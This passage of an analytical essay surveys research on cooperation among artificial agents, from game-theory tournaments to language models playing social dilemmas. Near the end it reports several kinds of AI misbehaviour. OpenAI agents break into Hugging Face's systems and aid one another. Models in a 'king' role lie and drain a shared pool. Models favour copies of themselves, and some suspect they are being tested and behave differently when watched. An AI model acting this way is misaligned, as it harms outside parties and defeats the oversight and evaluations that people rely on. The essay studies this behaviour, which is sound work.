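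If everyone else is Selfish, though, a player loses nothing by being Selfish too, since every strategy except Generous gets 4.11 from a Selfish opponent. Everyone being Selfish is therefore an equilibrium of this game, just as mutual defection was among programs. Glass argues that uncertainty rules this equilibrium out, because a player who gives every strategy in the pool at least a small chance of turning up will expect Cooperation Coalition to do better than Selfish, and so won't submit Selfish. This argument is convincing as long as the pool contains the strategies that might actually turn up.

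The order at the top deserves less confidence. Mirror beat Cooperation Coalition by 0.05, which is less than the value of any single decision. Glass traces this to Chivalry, the only strategy that punishes Cooperation Coalition for how it treats the generous. If Chivalry had not entered and the judge's other decisions had stayed the same, Cooperation Coalition would have scored 54.9, Conditional Cooperator 52.9 and Mirror 52.2. As in Axelrod's tournaments, the results depended heavily on which strategies entered, and this one had only nine, hand-picked from a larger collection of submitted and AI-written strategies. The published scores do follow from the published decisions, but the paper is a preprint by one author, who says that Claude drafted much of the text and helped write the analysis code.

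### Punishing or protecting the generous

Cooperation Coalition blocks the drift toward unconditional cooperation that undermines tit-for-tat. It takes from unconditional cooperators, so they do worse than their neighbours even when there are no defectors. Chivalry leaves unconditional cooperators alone and punishes those who exploit them. Exploitation was worthwhile for PrudentBot when its victims outnumbered such protectors by more than two to one, but here the ratio has to exceed about five to one.

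Chivalry takes from Cooperation Coalition because Cooperation Coalition takes from the innocent, and Cooperation Coalition takes from Chivalry because Chivalry shares with Generous. Each player ends up with 4.11 when both could have had 6.87. Both cooperate conditionally and would refuse a Selfish partner, but they conflict over how to treat a third party. Glass suggests that first contact between civilisations might fail this way, with no predator involved.

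To see which policy would win, he repeats a simple calculation. It starts with some mix of the nine strategies and finds each one's average payoff, *R*, against that mix. In the next mix, each strategy's share is proportional to *e*<sup>β*R*</sup>, where β sets how strongly payoffs matter. With β at 20, a lead of 0.15 makes a strategy about twenty times as common as its rival. He ran this from 2,000 random starting mixes until the shares settled, and they settled in one of two places:

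| Strategy | Punishing equilibrium | Protecting equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 33% | 30% |
| Cooperation Coalition | 33% | 0.8% |
| Conditional Cooperator | 33% | Almost none |
| Chivalry | Almost none | 19% |
| Anti-exploiter | Almost none | 17% |
| Universalizability | Almost none | 17% |
| Generous | Almost none | 17% |
| Share of starting mixes | 79.6% | 20.4% |

Cooperation Coalition usually wins because of how the process begins. In an even mix it earns 6.56 on average and Chivalry earns 6.41. That 0.15 lead is enough to make Chivalry almost disappear at the first step, before its punishment can have much effect. To win, Chivalry needs a starting share of roughly 10% plus 1.3 times Cooperation Coalition's share. A mix rich in Conditional Cooperators helps Chivalry grow, because Chivalry takes from them and they still give to it, even though the resulting equilibrium eliminates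 them.

The four-to-one ratio counts every possible starting mix of these nine strategies as equally likely, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. It is still useful to a rational agent, because Glass also reads the calculation as a description of authors thinking about one another. Each author guesses what the field will be, works out what would do well against it, realises that others are doing the same, and revises the guess. The starting mix then represents an author's first guess, so two equally careful authors with different first guesses could reach different equilibria.

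An agent that couldn't tell which equilibrium it would face should probably choose Mirror. In the punishing equilibrium, Mirror, Cooperation Coalition and Conditional Cooperator all average 6.87. In the protecting one, Mirror still averages 6.87, while Cooperation Coalition gets about 6.69 and Conditional Cooperator about 6.34. Mirror shares with unconditional cooperators and doesn't punish people who exploit them, so it avoids conflict with both the exploiters and the defenders of unconditional cooperators. It earns somewhat less than it could whenever unconditional cooperators are common and nobody defends them.

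### Authors who value everyone's payoff

An author might care about other players' payoffs too. Glass gives each author a weight λ, from 0 for someone who wants only its own payoff to 1 for someone who wants the highest total. λ works like *a*, the weight an agent puts on the other's gain in the donation game. Sharing with someone who will never share back lowers the sharer's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, so the author approves of it, taken by itself, when λ is above 0.68/3.43, or about 0.197.

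An author with λ at 1 is far above that threshold, and each time it shares, it raises the total by 2.76. In the punishing equilibrium, it still does more good by submitting Mirror than Generous, because its text also affects whether others share with it, and their sharing raises the total too. Encounters with Mirror there always end with both sides sharing, for a combined payoff of 13.74. Two thirds of the players take from Generous, so encounters with Generous produce only 11.90 on average.

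An altruist who chooses separately can ignore encounters between other players, since it can't affect them. Glass also considers altruists who expect one another to reason alike and so choose as a bloc. He fixes the bloc's strategy, lets everyone else adjust, and measures the total. For every bloc size he tried, from 5% to 50% of the field, Generous came eighth out of nine, ahead only of Selfish. A bloc of Generous players makes exploitation more rewarding without deterring it. Cooperation Coalition came first, with Chivalry and Mirror almost level.

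This is a reasonable argument against naive generosity, but part of the harm comes from the other strategies in the pool. Generous lowers the total mainly because strategies such as Cooperation Coalition take from it, and in the protecting equilibrium it loses almost nothing. Surprisingly, adding altruistic authors makes the protecting equilibrium less likely. Once about 11% of authors care only about the total and the rest care only about themselves, that equilibrium disappears, leaving the one in which Generous dies out.

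### What half is worth

All of this depends on an equal share being worth much more than half as much as the whole sum. Suppose keeping everything is worth 1 to a player and an equal share is worth σ. Over two rounds, two players who share get 2σ each, and two who keep everything on their turn get 1 each. If σ is below one half, keeping everything is better for both, and a player gains nothing by sharing even with someone certain to reciprocate.

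Glass's simulations change abruptly at that point. Selfish makes up 91% of the population when σ is 0.05, 9% when it is 0.51, and almost none by 0.55. In the tournament σ is ln 31/ln 61, or about 0.835. The protecting equilibrium needs σ above 0.8, which under logarithmic utility means a sum of more than about 26 units. With a smaller sum, only the punishing equilibrium remains.

We can safely assume that σ is above one half for humans and money, because most people value their first thirty dollars more than their next thirty. A blank-slate agent could have any goal. If it wants as many trees as possible and each unit plants one tree, σ is exactly one half. Two such agents get 60 trees each whether they share or take turns, so neither gains by cooperating. If it needs all 60 units to build a bridge and can't save any between rounds, half the sum is worth nothing and σ is 0. Glass acknowledges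 that the cooperative results depend on the stronger party having diminishing returns. The donation game assumes that help is worth more to the receiver than to the giver, but here that depends on the agent's goal.

### Uncertain power

Every strategy in the tournament is dictator exactly as often as it is recipient, which is an odd feature in a model of very unequal civilisations. The next calculation uses Glass's payoffs, but he doesn't make it himself. Let an agent meet a reciprocator, who shares only with those who would share, and let *p* be the chance that the agent turns out to be the dictator. An agent that would share gets ln 31 in either role. One that would take gets ln 61 as dictator and nothing as recipient. Sharing is the better policy when

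ln 31 > *p* ln 61, or *p* < ln 31/ln 61 ≈ 0.835.

If the agent is equally likely to be the dictator or the recipient, sharing is worth 3.43 and taking 2.06. If it is 90% sure of being the dictator, taking is worth 3.70, which is more than sharing, so it should take. The probability above which it should take equals σ. This threshold is therefore one half for the agent that plants trees, and it rises slowly as the stakes grow, to about 0.95 for a sum of a million units.

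The calculation assumes that the partner is certain to read the agent correctly and respond accordingly. If being a sharer raises the agent's chance of receiving a share by only 50 percentage points, *p* must be below about 0.72 for sharing to be better than taking. If it raises that chance by 10 points, *p* must be below about 0.34, so an agent equally likely to be dictator or recipient should take.

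When *p* is 1, the agent gets 4.11 by taking and 3.43 by sharing, whatever the recipient's strategy is. It has no reason to share, even if it reads that the recipient is a perfect reciprocator. A party certain to stay the stronger is therefore in the position Hume described, even though it knows exactly how fairly the weaker creatures would have treated it.

The tournament can't distinguish cooperation conditional on conduct from cooperation conditional on power, because all the recipients have the same power. A strategy that followed Mirror's rule with anyone who would one day be dictator, and took from everyone else, would have shared with the same eight strategies in this pool as Mirror did. Glass accepts that power matters here. In his account, a party's standing depends on being able to reason about others, having a readable strategy and having some potential to be the dictator, while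 the capacity to suffer doesn't affect the payoffs. He applies this to AI models, whose computing power and continued operation are up to humans and who have no recourse "for now". By the calculation above, purely self-interested humans would need to ask how likely that is to change, and whether the models would then care how people had been disposed to treat them.

### The argument from a still stronger agent

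An agent that is sure to stay stronger than its present partner may still meet somebody stronger than itself. In a long line of civilisations, each discovered by a more powerful one, each might treat the civilisation it discovers the way that civilisation treated the weaker one it had discovered. With Glass's payoffs, sharing with the weaker party then means giving up 0.68 now for a possible 3.43 later, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of receiving a share from the stronger party by more than 19.7 percentage points. Everyone taking from everyone weaker is also an equilibrium, so the argument works only for an agent that has reason to expect the sharing equilibrium.

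The case for sharing needs three things to be true: a stronger agent must exist and turn up, it must be able to find out how the weak fared, and it must respond to what it finds. If an agent gives each of these a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the product is 21.6%, which is just enough to justify sharing. At 50% each, the product is 12.5% and the agent should take. A reward that may be millions of years away also counts for less if the agent discounts the future, and by then an agent that kept everything may have outgrown the one that shared.

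The stronger agent's response is the hardest part to justify, because it also gains 0.68 by taking, whatever the weaker agent did in the past. If it doesn't care about justice, it will share only because it fears a still stronger agent. Sharing therefore depends on no agent being confident that it is the strongest there will ever be. An agent that knew it was the strongest would take. An agent that knew it would meet that one next would expect to lose its share whatever it did, so it would take too. The same reasoning then applies to each weaker agent in turn, just as it applies to each earlier round when the last round is known.

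One reply is that no agent can be confident that nobody more powerful is judging it. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* describes simulations designed to make an agent falsely believe that it rules its universe and that nobody could challenge it, while it decides how to treat weaker agents. An agent that seems to have absolute power might be in such a test. This raises the chance of a hidden judge, but the agent also needs grounds for thinking that the judge would reward kindness rather than, say, efficiency.

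Nick Bostrom gives a broader reason to expect someone stronger. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, he claims that human civilisation most likely exists within a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation or gods. He thinks humility may suit our inferior position. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on assumptions that need better grounding, about what advanced beings want, how rational they are and whether their thinking converges. That seems fair, because the argument needs the judges to share a standard, and even Glass's nine short texts produced two standards whose followers punish each other.

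Suppose the agent meets a weak party that shares with everyone. A stronger agent following Chivalry's rule would punish the first agent for taking from that party, while one following Cooperation Coalition's rule would punish it for sharing. A dictator following Mirror's rule would consider only how the agent would treat the dictator. Sharing with weak reciprocators is safer because all three rules allow it in principle. However, the judge in Glass's tournament had Chivalry take from Conditional Cooperator. These rules may not cover a creature with no strategy to read, such as a cow.

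The argument looks better for small gifts than for equal shares. With logarithmic utility, a dictator who gives away 1 of its 60 units loses about 0.017 in utility, and the recipient gains 0.69. The gift is worthwhile if it raises the chance that a stronger agent will one day do the same for the dictator by only about 2.4 percentage points. If that depends on three independent conditions, each with a 30% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 2.7%, which is just enough. An agent could reasonably conclude that it should give the weak a sixtieth of what it has, but see no reason to give them half.

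## Built and trained agents in social dilemmas

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. It starts with no sympathy or spite, only the reward its programmers chose. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, call such agents "blank slates", a description that fits them better than it fits any person or animal. Researchers have put many of these agents into social dilemmas, a family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

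### Why simple learners defect

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, trained pairs of very simple learners. Each learner has a single adjustable number that sets its chance of cooperating, and it keeps moving that number in whichever direction raises its reward. The learners play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which is the donation game used so far with 1 added to every payoff.

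In the donation game, a learner that cooperates with probability *p* has an average payoff of 3*q* − *p*, where *q* is its partner's probability of cooperating. The learner controls only *p*, so every adjustment it makes lowers *p*. Two learners that both start at 50% average 1 each. When both drop to 40%, each gains 0.1 from its own change but loses 0.3 from its partner's, so their average falls to 0.8, and it keeps falling as they continue to adjust.

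Repeating the game makes cooperation worthwhile with a partner that reciprocates, but learners may never discover this. Suppose an act of cooperation raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by *d*. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the act is worth 0.9 × 3 × *d* − 1, which is positive only if *d* is above 0.37. For a tit-for-tat partner *d* is 1, but an untrained partner acts roughly at random, so *d* is close to 0. Each learner therefore starts to defect before the other has become worth cooperating with. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) describe mutual defection as a frequent result when agents learn independently.

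Baumann and colleagues got their learners to cooperate by adding a third program, a planner, which could raise or lower each learner's reward by up to 3 after seeing the learner's action. The planner chose these bonuses and penalties by predicting how they would affect the learners' next learning step. At first it rewarded cooperation. Once defection had become rare, it switched to penalizing defectors, which required smaller total changes to rewards because there were few defections to penalize.

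In some games, cooperation continued after the researchers switched the planner off. One would expect this in a stag hunt, where a player who abandons mutual cooperation gets less. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, once the planner is off, a player again gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. The learners had adapted to the planner's power over their rewards and had acquired no concern for each other.

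### Judging a partner by results

Peysakhovich and Lerer wanted to build conditional cooperation into agents that can't see what their partner does. In one of their games, two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake. Fish appear on each side, swim across and mature on the way. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so an agent that leaves a young fish alone loses 1 and gives its partner 3, as in the story of the pump.

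The method has four steps:

1. Train a pair of agents, each of which receives only its own reward. They learn to catch every fish they can.
2. Train another pair in which each agent receives the sum of both rewards. They learn to leave the young fish.
3. Simulate many games between two cooperative agents, and many between a cooperative agent and a selfish one. These show how much a cooperator should have earned by any given moment, depending on what its partner is doing. Set a threshold between the two amounts, close to the higher one.
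4. In the real game, follow the cooperative policy while earnings are above the threshold and the selfish policy while they are below it.

In the donation game, a cooperator averages 2 a round with another cooperator and −1 with a defector. If the threshold is 5% of the way from 2 to −1, it is 1.85. An agent whose partner always defects loses 1 in the opening round and then defects in every later round, as tit-for-tat does. A partner that has lost the agent's cooperation can regain it by cooperating for a while as the agent defects. If the agent's average has fallen to 1.8 after a hundred rounds, five such rounds are enough.

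For the games they consider, Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if the partner cooperates, both players get the full value of cooperation in the long run. They also prove that a partner who keeps the agent's average below the threshold does no better in the long run than under mutual defection. A partner can still gain a little by defecting in slightly under 5% of rounds, which keeps the agent's average above the threshold and gives the partner an average of almost 2.05.

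A larger problem is that the agent can't distinguish a partner that won't help from one that can't. If no fish appear on the partner's side of the lake, none swim across, and the agent's catch falls just as it would if the partner had eaten them all. A rule meant to respond to the partner's conduct then responds to its inability to help.

### Changing goals and changing incentives

The second training step rewards an agent with the sum of both payoffs, which changes its goal, so the donation game is no longer a dilemma for it. The threshold rule in the fourth step instead makes cooperation the better choice for a partner that cares only about itself.

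Peysakhovich and Lerer compared the two in a modified version of the video game Pong. A player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the pair does best if nobody scores. The last row of the table shows a rival method that estimates how much the partner stands to gain from each selfish move, keeps a running total, and defects long enough to cancel out that gain.

| Agent | Score against a copy | Score against a defector, compared with defecting too | What a partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting |
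|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Always defects | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| Threshold rule | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Running debt | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

Unconditional cooperators did perfectly with one another, but a partner could gain 12.3 points by defecting on them. The same partner would lose 3.3 points by defecting on an agent that followed the threshold rule. Concern for others needn't make an agent so exploitable. These cooperators had trained only with other cooperators, so they had no chance to learn to withhold help.

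The threshold rule fails when results are a poor guide to behaviour. In a riskier version of Pong, each time a player scored, the other player had a one in ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing. The average loss was still 2, but over 1,000 time steps the agent often noticed defection too late, and its partner gained 5.7 points by defecting. An agent using the debt method judges its partner's moves rather than their results, so the partner still had a reason to cooperate. People also seem to respond more to results. In an experiment that Peysakhovich and Lerer cite, one player chose between a die that would probably divide money fairly and one that probably wouldn't, and the others reacted mostly to how the die landed.

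As in the earlier comparison of two goals, an agent has a reason to help someone who can never return the favor only if it cares about others.

### Learners that influence each other

An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy to do better against its partner's current strategy. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Foerster and colleagues added an estimate of how each adjustment would change the partner's next one. If an agent starts refusing to help after a defection, its partner's next adjustment will be toward cooperating, and the agent can anticipate this. Two such learners arrived at tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners ended up defecting.

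The agents were still trained to maximize only their own reward. Baumann and colleagues point out that each agent tries to shape the other's learning to its own advantage, which doesn't always lead to cooperation. Weis and colleagues add that the method requires rigid assumptions about how the partner learns, and that these are wrong if the partner uses the same method.

Ordinary learners can also discover punishment without such foresight. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, and then prices gradually rose again. For the firms, this is successful conditional cooperation, but customers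 pay the higher prices and can respond only by buying less.

Weis and colleagues found that training against varied partners can replace the special machinery. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half the games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy with a one-round memory. The agents had to work out during play which kind of partner they had. Under two different training methods, they learned to cooperate with one another. When the researchers told them who the partner was, or trained them only against another learner, the agents ended up defecting.

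The explanation depends on extortion, a strategy in which an agent rewards its partner for cooperating but keeps most of the gains. To do well against many fixed strategies, an agent has to adapt to its partner within a match. But an agent that adapts is easy to extort, because it will accept any arrangement that leaves it slightly better off. Weis and colleagues froze one adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When they then trained two extortioners against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation, and both ended up cooperating much more. This depended on both agents still being able to learn, since two extortioners with fixed strategies would have been stuck at 0.

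This is probably the best evidence so far that agents with purely selfish rewards can learn to cooperate conditionally on their own, although the researchers had to give them varied partners and make them uncertain about those partners. Agents that learn to find best responses will also exploit an unconditional cooperator.

### An agent that looks for its own kind

Concern for others can be conditional. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It adds other players' payoffs to its own, multiplying each player's payoff by its estimate of the probability that the player follows the same rule. The weight *a* that an agent puts on another's gain was fixed in the earlier examples, but this agent revises it after every move it sees.

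In their illustration, a gift takes 1 from the giver and is worth 3 to the receiver. The agent gives whenever its belief that the other player is its own type is above one third. That belief starts at 50%, so it gives to a stranger. Suppose the only other types are selfish players and unconditional altruists, equally likely, and players make the wrong move by mistake 2.5% of the time. If the stranger keeps on the first move, the agent's belief drops below 5% and it stops giving.

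If Bob has just refused Alice, her refusal in return tells him little about her, because a reciprocator would do the same. If she gives to him anyway, he concludes that she is an altruist. The rule puts no weight on altruists' payoffs, so Bob then stops giving to her. Like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, this agent exploits altruists once it recognises them. That takes time, because altruists and reciprocators behave alike until one of them meets a selfish player.

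Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in evolving populations of ten, where the payoffs and the number of options changed with every interaction. Giving lowered the giver's payoff by 1 on average and raised the recipient's by 5. Selfish players won when pairs met only once or twice, but the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when pairs met three or more times. In nine-round games, it stayed ahead of selfish players until about 30% of actions were mistakes. It could also succeed when no pair met twice, if enough interactions were public. In that setting, misperception did more damage than mistaken actions, and selfish players took over once observers misread about 7.5% of what they saw.

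In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent competed against tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, extortioners and others. It was the most common type at nearly every combination of settings tested, including many where defection had won when the agent was absent. However, it had the advantage of starting with beliefs that covered the types of player in the competition, and a real agent would rarely have such a complete list.

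Under this rule, the agent's help also depends on a neighbour's presumed character, whether or not the neighbour can return the favour. Suppose a neighbour is leaving tomorrow and has never had a chance to act. The agent's belief about that neighbour is still at its starting value of 50%, so lending the pump is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the agent. That is more than the 1 it gives up, so it lends. But the agent's designers gave it this conditional concern for others. The simulations show that the concern can be advantageous, but they don't show that an agent without it would help.

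### Language models with selfish instructions

Language models, by contrast, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many descriptions of people returning favours and holding grudges, and advice about both. A model that shares or retaliates may be reproducing what people do, so its behaviour is poor evidence about an agent with no social inheritance.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas. Every model defected throughout the one-shot versions. Older models had often been more generous, and the paper cites a study that found them unusually forgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

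They then added four kinds of arrangement that can make cooperation rational. The first two are repeated play with the same partner and play with changing partners who can see one another's records. The third is a mediator that announces its policy in advance. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate their decision to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. In the donation game, delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 0 if the other player delegates too.

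The fourth is a contract under which players pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose two players agree that a defector pays the other 2 units. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 1 instead of −1, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

Contracts and mediators worked best, while cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when the models faced varied partners. Cooperation increased when the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. The models usually justified their choices at least partly by self-interest. Since they had been instructed to pursue selfish goals, this shows that they could recognise when cooperation serves such a goal, but not what they would have done without those instructions.

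Tewolde and colleagues prefer arrangements like these to prompts or training that make models more caring, because those measures work only if every developer or user chooses to apply them. But the theorem behind the arrangements covers only outcomes that every player prefers to the original equilibrium. A dictator who keeps the whole sum prefers no other division, so there is no such outcome for a contract or mediator to secure.

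### Bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies unequal power. Four copies of a language model draw money from a shared pool that starts at $120. After each of up to twelve rounds, the money left in the pool doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. An agent that takes a dollar therefore gains a twelfth of a dollar, while each of the others loses a quarter of a dollar.

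In the baseline, the four agents are equals, and each takes up to $30 at the same time. The other three conditions have one dominant agent and three subordinates. Borah ran eleven models five times in each condition and counted the runs that lasted all twelve rounds. The last column shows the average drop from the baseline.

| Dominant agent | Its powers | Fall in survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | Moves last, sees what the others took, and may take up to $30 | 34.5% |
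| King | The same, but may take everything that is left | 72.7% |
| King who can mislead | The same as a king, but also announces the size of the pool and may lie | 87.3% |

The loaded words don't seem to be responsible. Borah reran the king condition for two models with neutral labels such as "Agent D", and the results hardly changed. The $30 limit helped a good deal. In the six models that Borah analysed most closely, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average under a boss and 4.5 under a king. In those six, letting the king lie had no statistically clear further effect on how long the pool lasted, although the kings lied in 94% of rounds.

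A selfish king would hold back even if the peasants could do nothing to him, because the pool refills if he leaves enough in it. Suppose the peasants take $12 each and leave $84. A king who takes it all earns $28 and ends the game. If he takes $15 instead, he earns $22.25 and the pool refills, so twelve such rounds earn him $267. The kings' power over the peasants therefore doesn't by itself explain why they grab what they can, although it seems to at first.

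GPT-4o-mini's kings nevertheless took about 96% of what they found and ruined the pool in the first round. Agents in its groups ended with about $10 each, compared with $238 in GPT-4o's. Ignorance doesn't fully explain this, because in a separate test all six models chose a sustainable plan over immediate grabbing more than 90% of the time. Borah's results are therefore good evidence that these models handled power badly, but weak evidence about what a competent self-interested agent would do with it. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and o3, are also well over a year old.

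GPT-4o's kings behaved more like the competent agent. They typically took about $15 a round until the last round, when they took about $75 and explained that the pool no longer had a future to protect. Taking that much gained a king about $6 and cost each peasant almost $19. A king that gave the peasants' losses more than a ninth of the weight it gave its own gains would have left the money alone. The last round suggests that the kings had very little consideration for the peasants, although their restraint in the first eleven rounds had looked like it.

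Dominant agents generally took more than subordinates. GPT-5 took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round as boss, and in about 8% of rounds as a worker. Two people read 360 samples of the models' reasoning and judged whether each was prosocial or self-interested. They rated subordinates' reasoning as more prosocial in most models, but they rated o3's reasoning as prosocial in 83% of samples as boss and 68% as worker. Each of these percentages is based on about ten samples, so small differences mean little.

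Borah also compared the models with people who had played the king's game in an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker. Human kings took $18.16 on average, close to the $17.40 that GPT-4o's kings took in their first round. But the people played only once, so concern for future rounds can't explain their restraint. The comparison also has an error somewhere, since it lists the human peasants as leaving $13.41, less than the kings then took.

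### Incentives or identity

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some appeared to give up part of their own chance of completing the task to help the group. They may have cared about the group, or each may have wanted something that the others' success would produce. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, argue that the public evidence can't show which motive they had. In situations where an agent's rewards conflict with a copy's, an agent that cares about its copies should keep helping, while one that helps because their goals match should stop.

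Perrault and Wilder therefore propose changing one possible cause at a time and watching what the agent does. If a model becomes more generous when future partners can see its choices, some of its generosity is instrumental. If it treats two partners differately although they are equally useful to it, some of its concern is probably terminal. Treating them the same would not rule out terminal concern, because the model might care about both equally.

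They tried this on three recent models in a simulated world where each model earns credits, pays 10 credits per round for upkeep, and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. The model chooses between packages of tasks and credits for itself and another model. In the basic setting, the other model gets no information about the choice.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as highly as its own if the prompt described that model as its continuation, as a fork of itself or as having similar goals, and less highly otherwise. It often accepted shutdown so that its "continuation" could have 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a "fork". The two descriptions differed only in that word, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that the model's concern depends on how close the other model seems to it. GPT-5.6 Sol also gave others more when its choices were public, which suggests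 it had instrumental reasons as well. GLM 5.3 showed a similar mixture.

Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly everyone's credits as highly as its own and would shut down to keep another model running. Making its choices public changed little. It was more willing to let another model shut down if that model spent its spare credits on video games. When told that the aim was a high average score over many simulations, Fable favoured copies of itself, as an agent might if it expected its copies to reason the same way. The other two models became more selfish under that instruction.

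In the basic setting, the partner can't reward or punish anyone, so Fable's behaviour there comes closest in these experiments to cooperation that doesn't depend on power. GPT-5.6 Sol's cooperation depends heavily on similarity, which is neither conduct nor power. But in both cases, the behaviour is weak evidence of motive. The two-word test assumes that a fork and a continuation are equally useful to the model, but the model may not value them equally. A model trained to sound considerate might also pick the generous package out of habit, even if the other's good served none of its goals. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can alter the results dramatically.

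A model's own explanations are only limited evidence of why it acts as it does. Some changes in behaviour barely showed up in the reasoning, especially for GPT-5.6 Sol, for which only summaries are available. A model may also not believe that its choices are private. GLM 5.3 mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation in 19% of its responses in the basic setting, and other models may have suspected this without saying so. An agent that suspects an experimenter is watching can have a selfish reason to share, even if the prompt promises that the other model will never find out.
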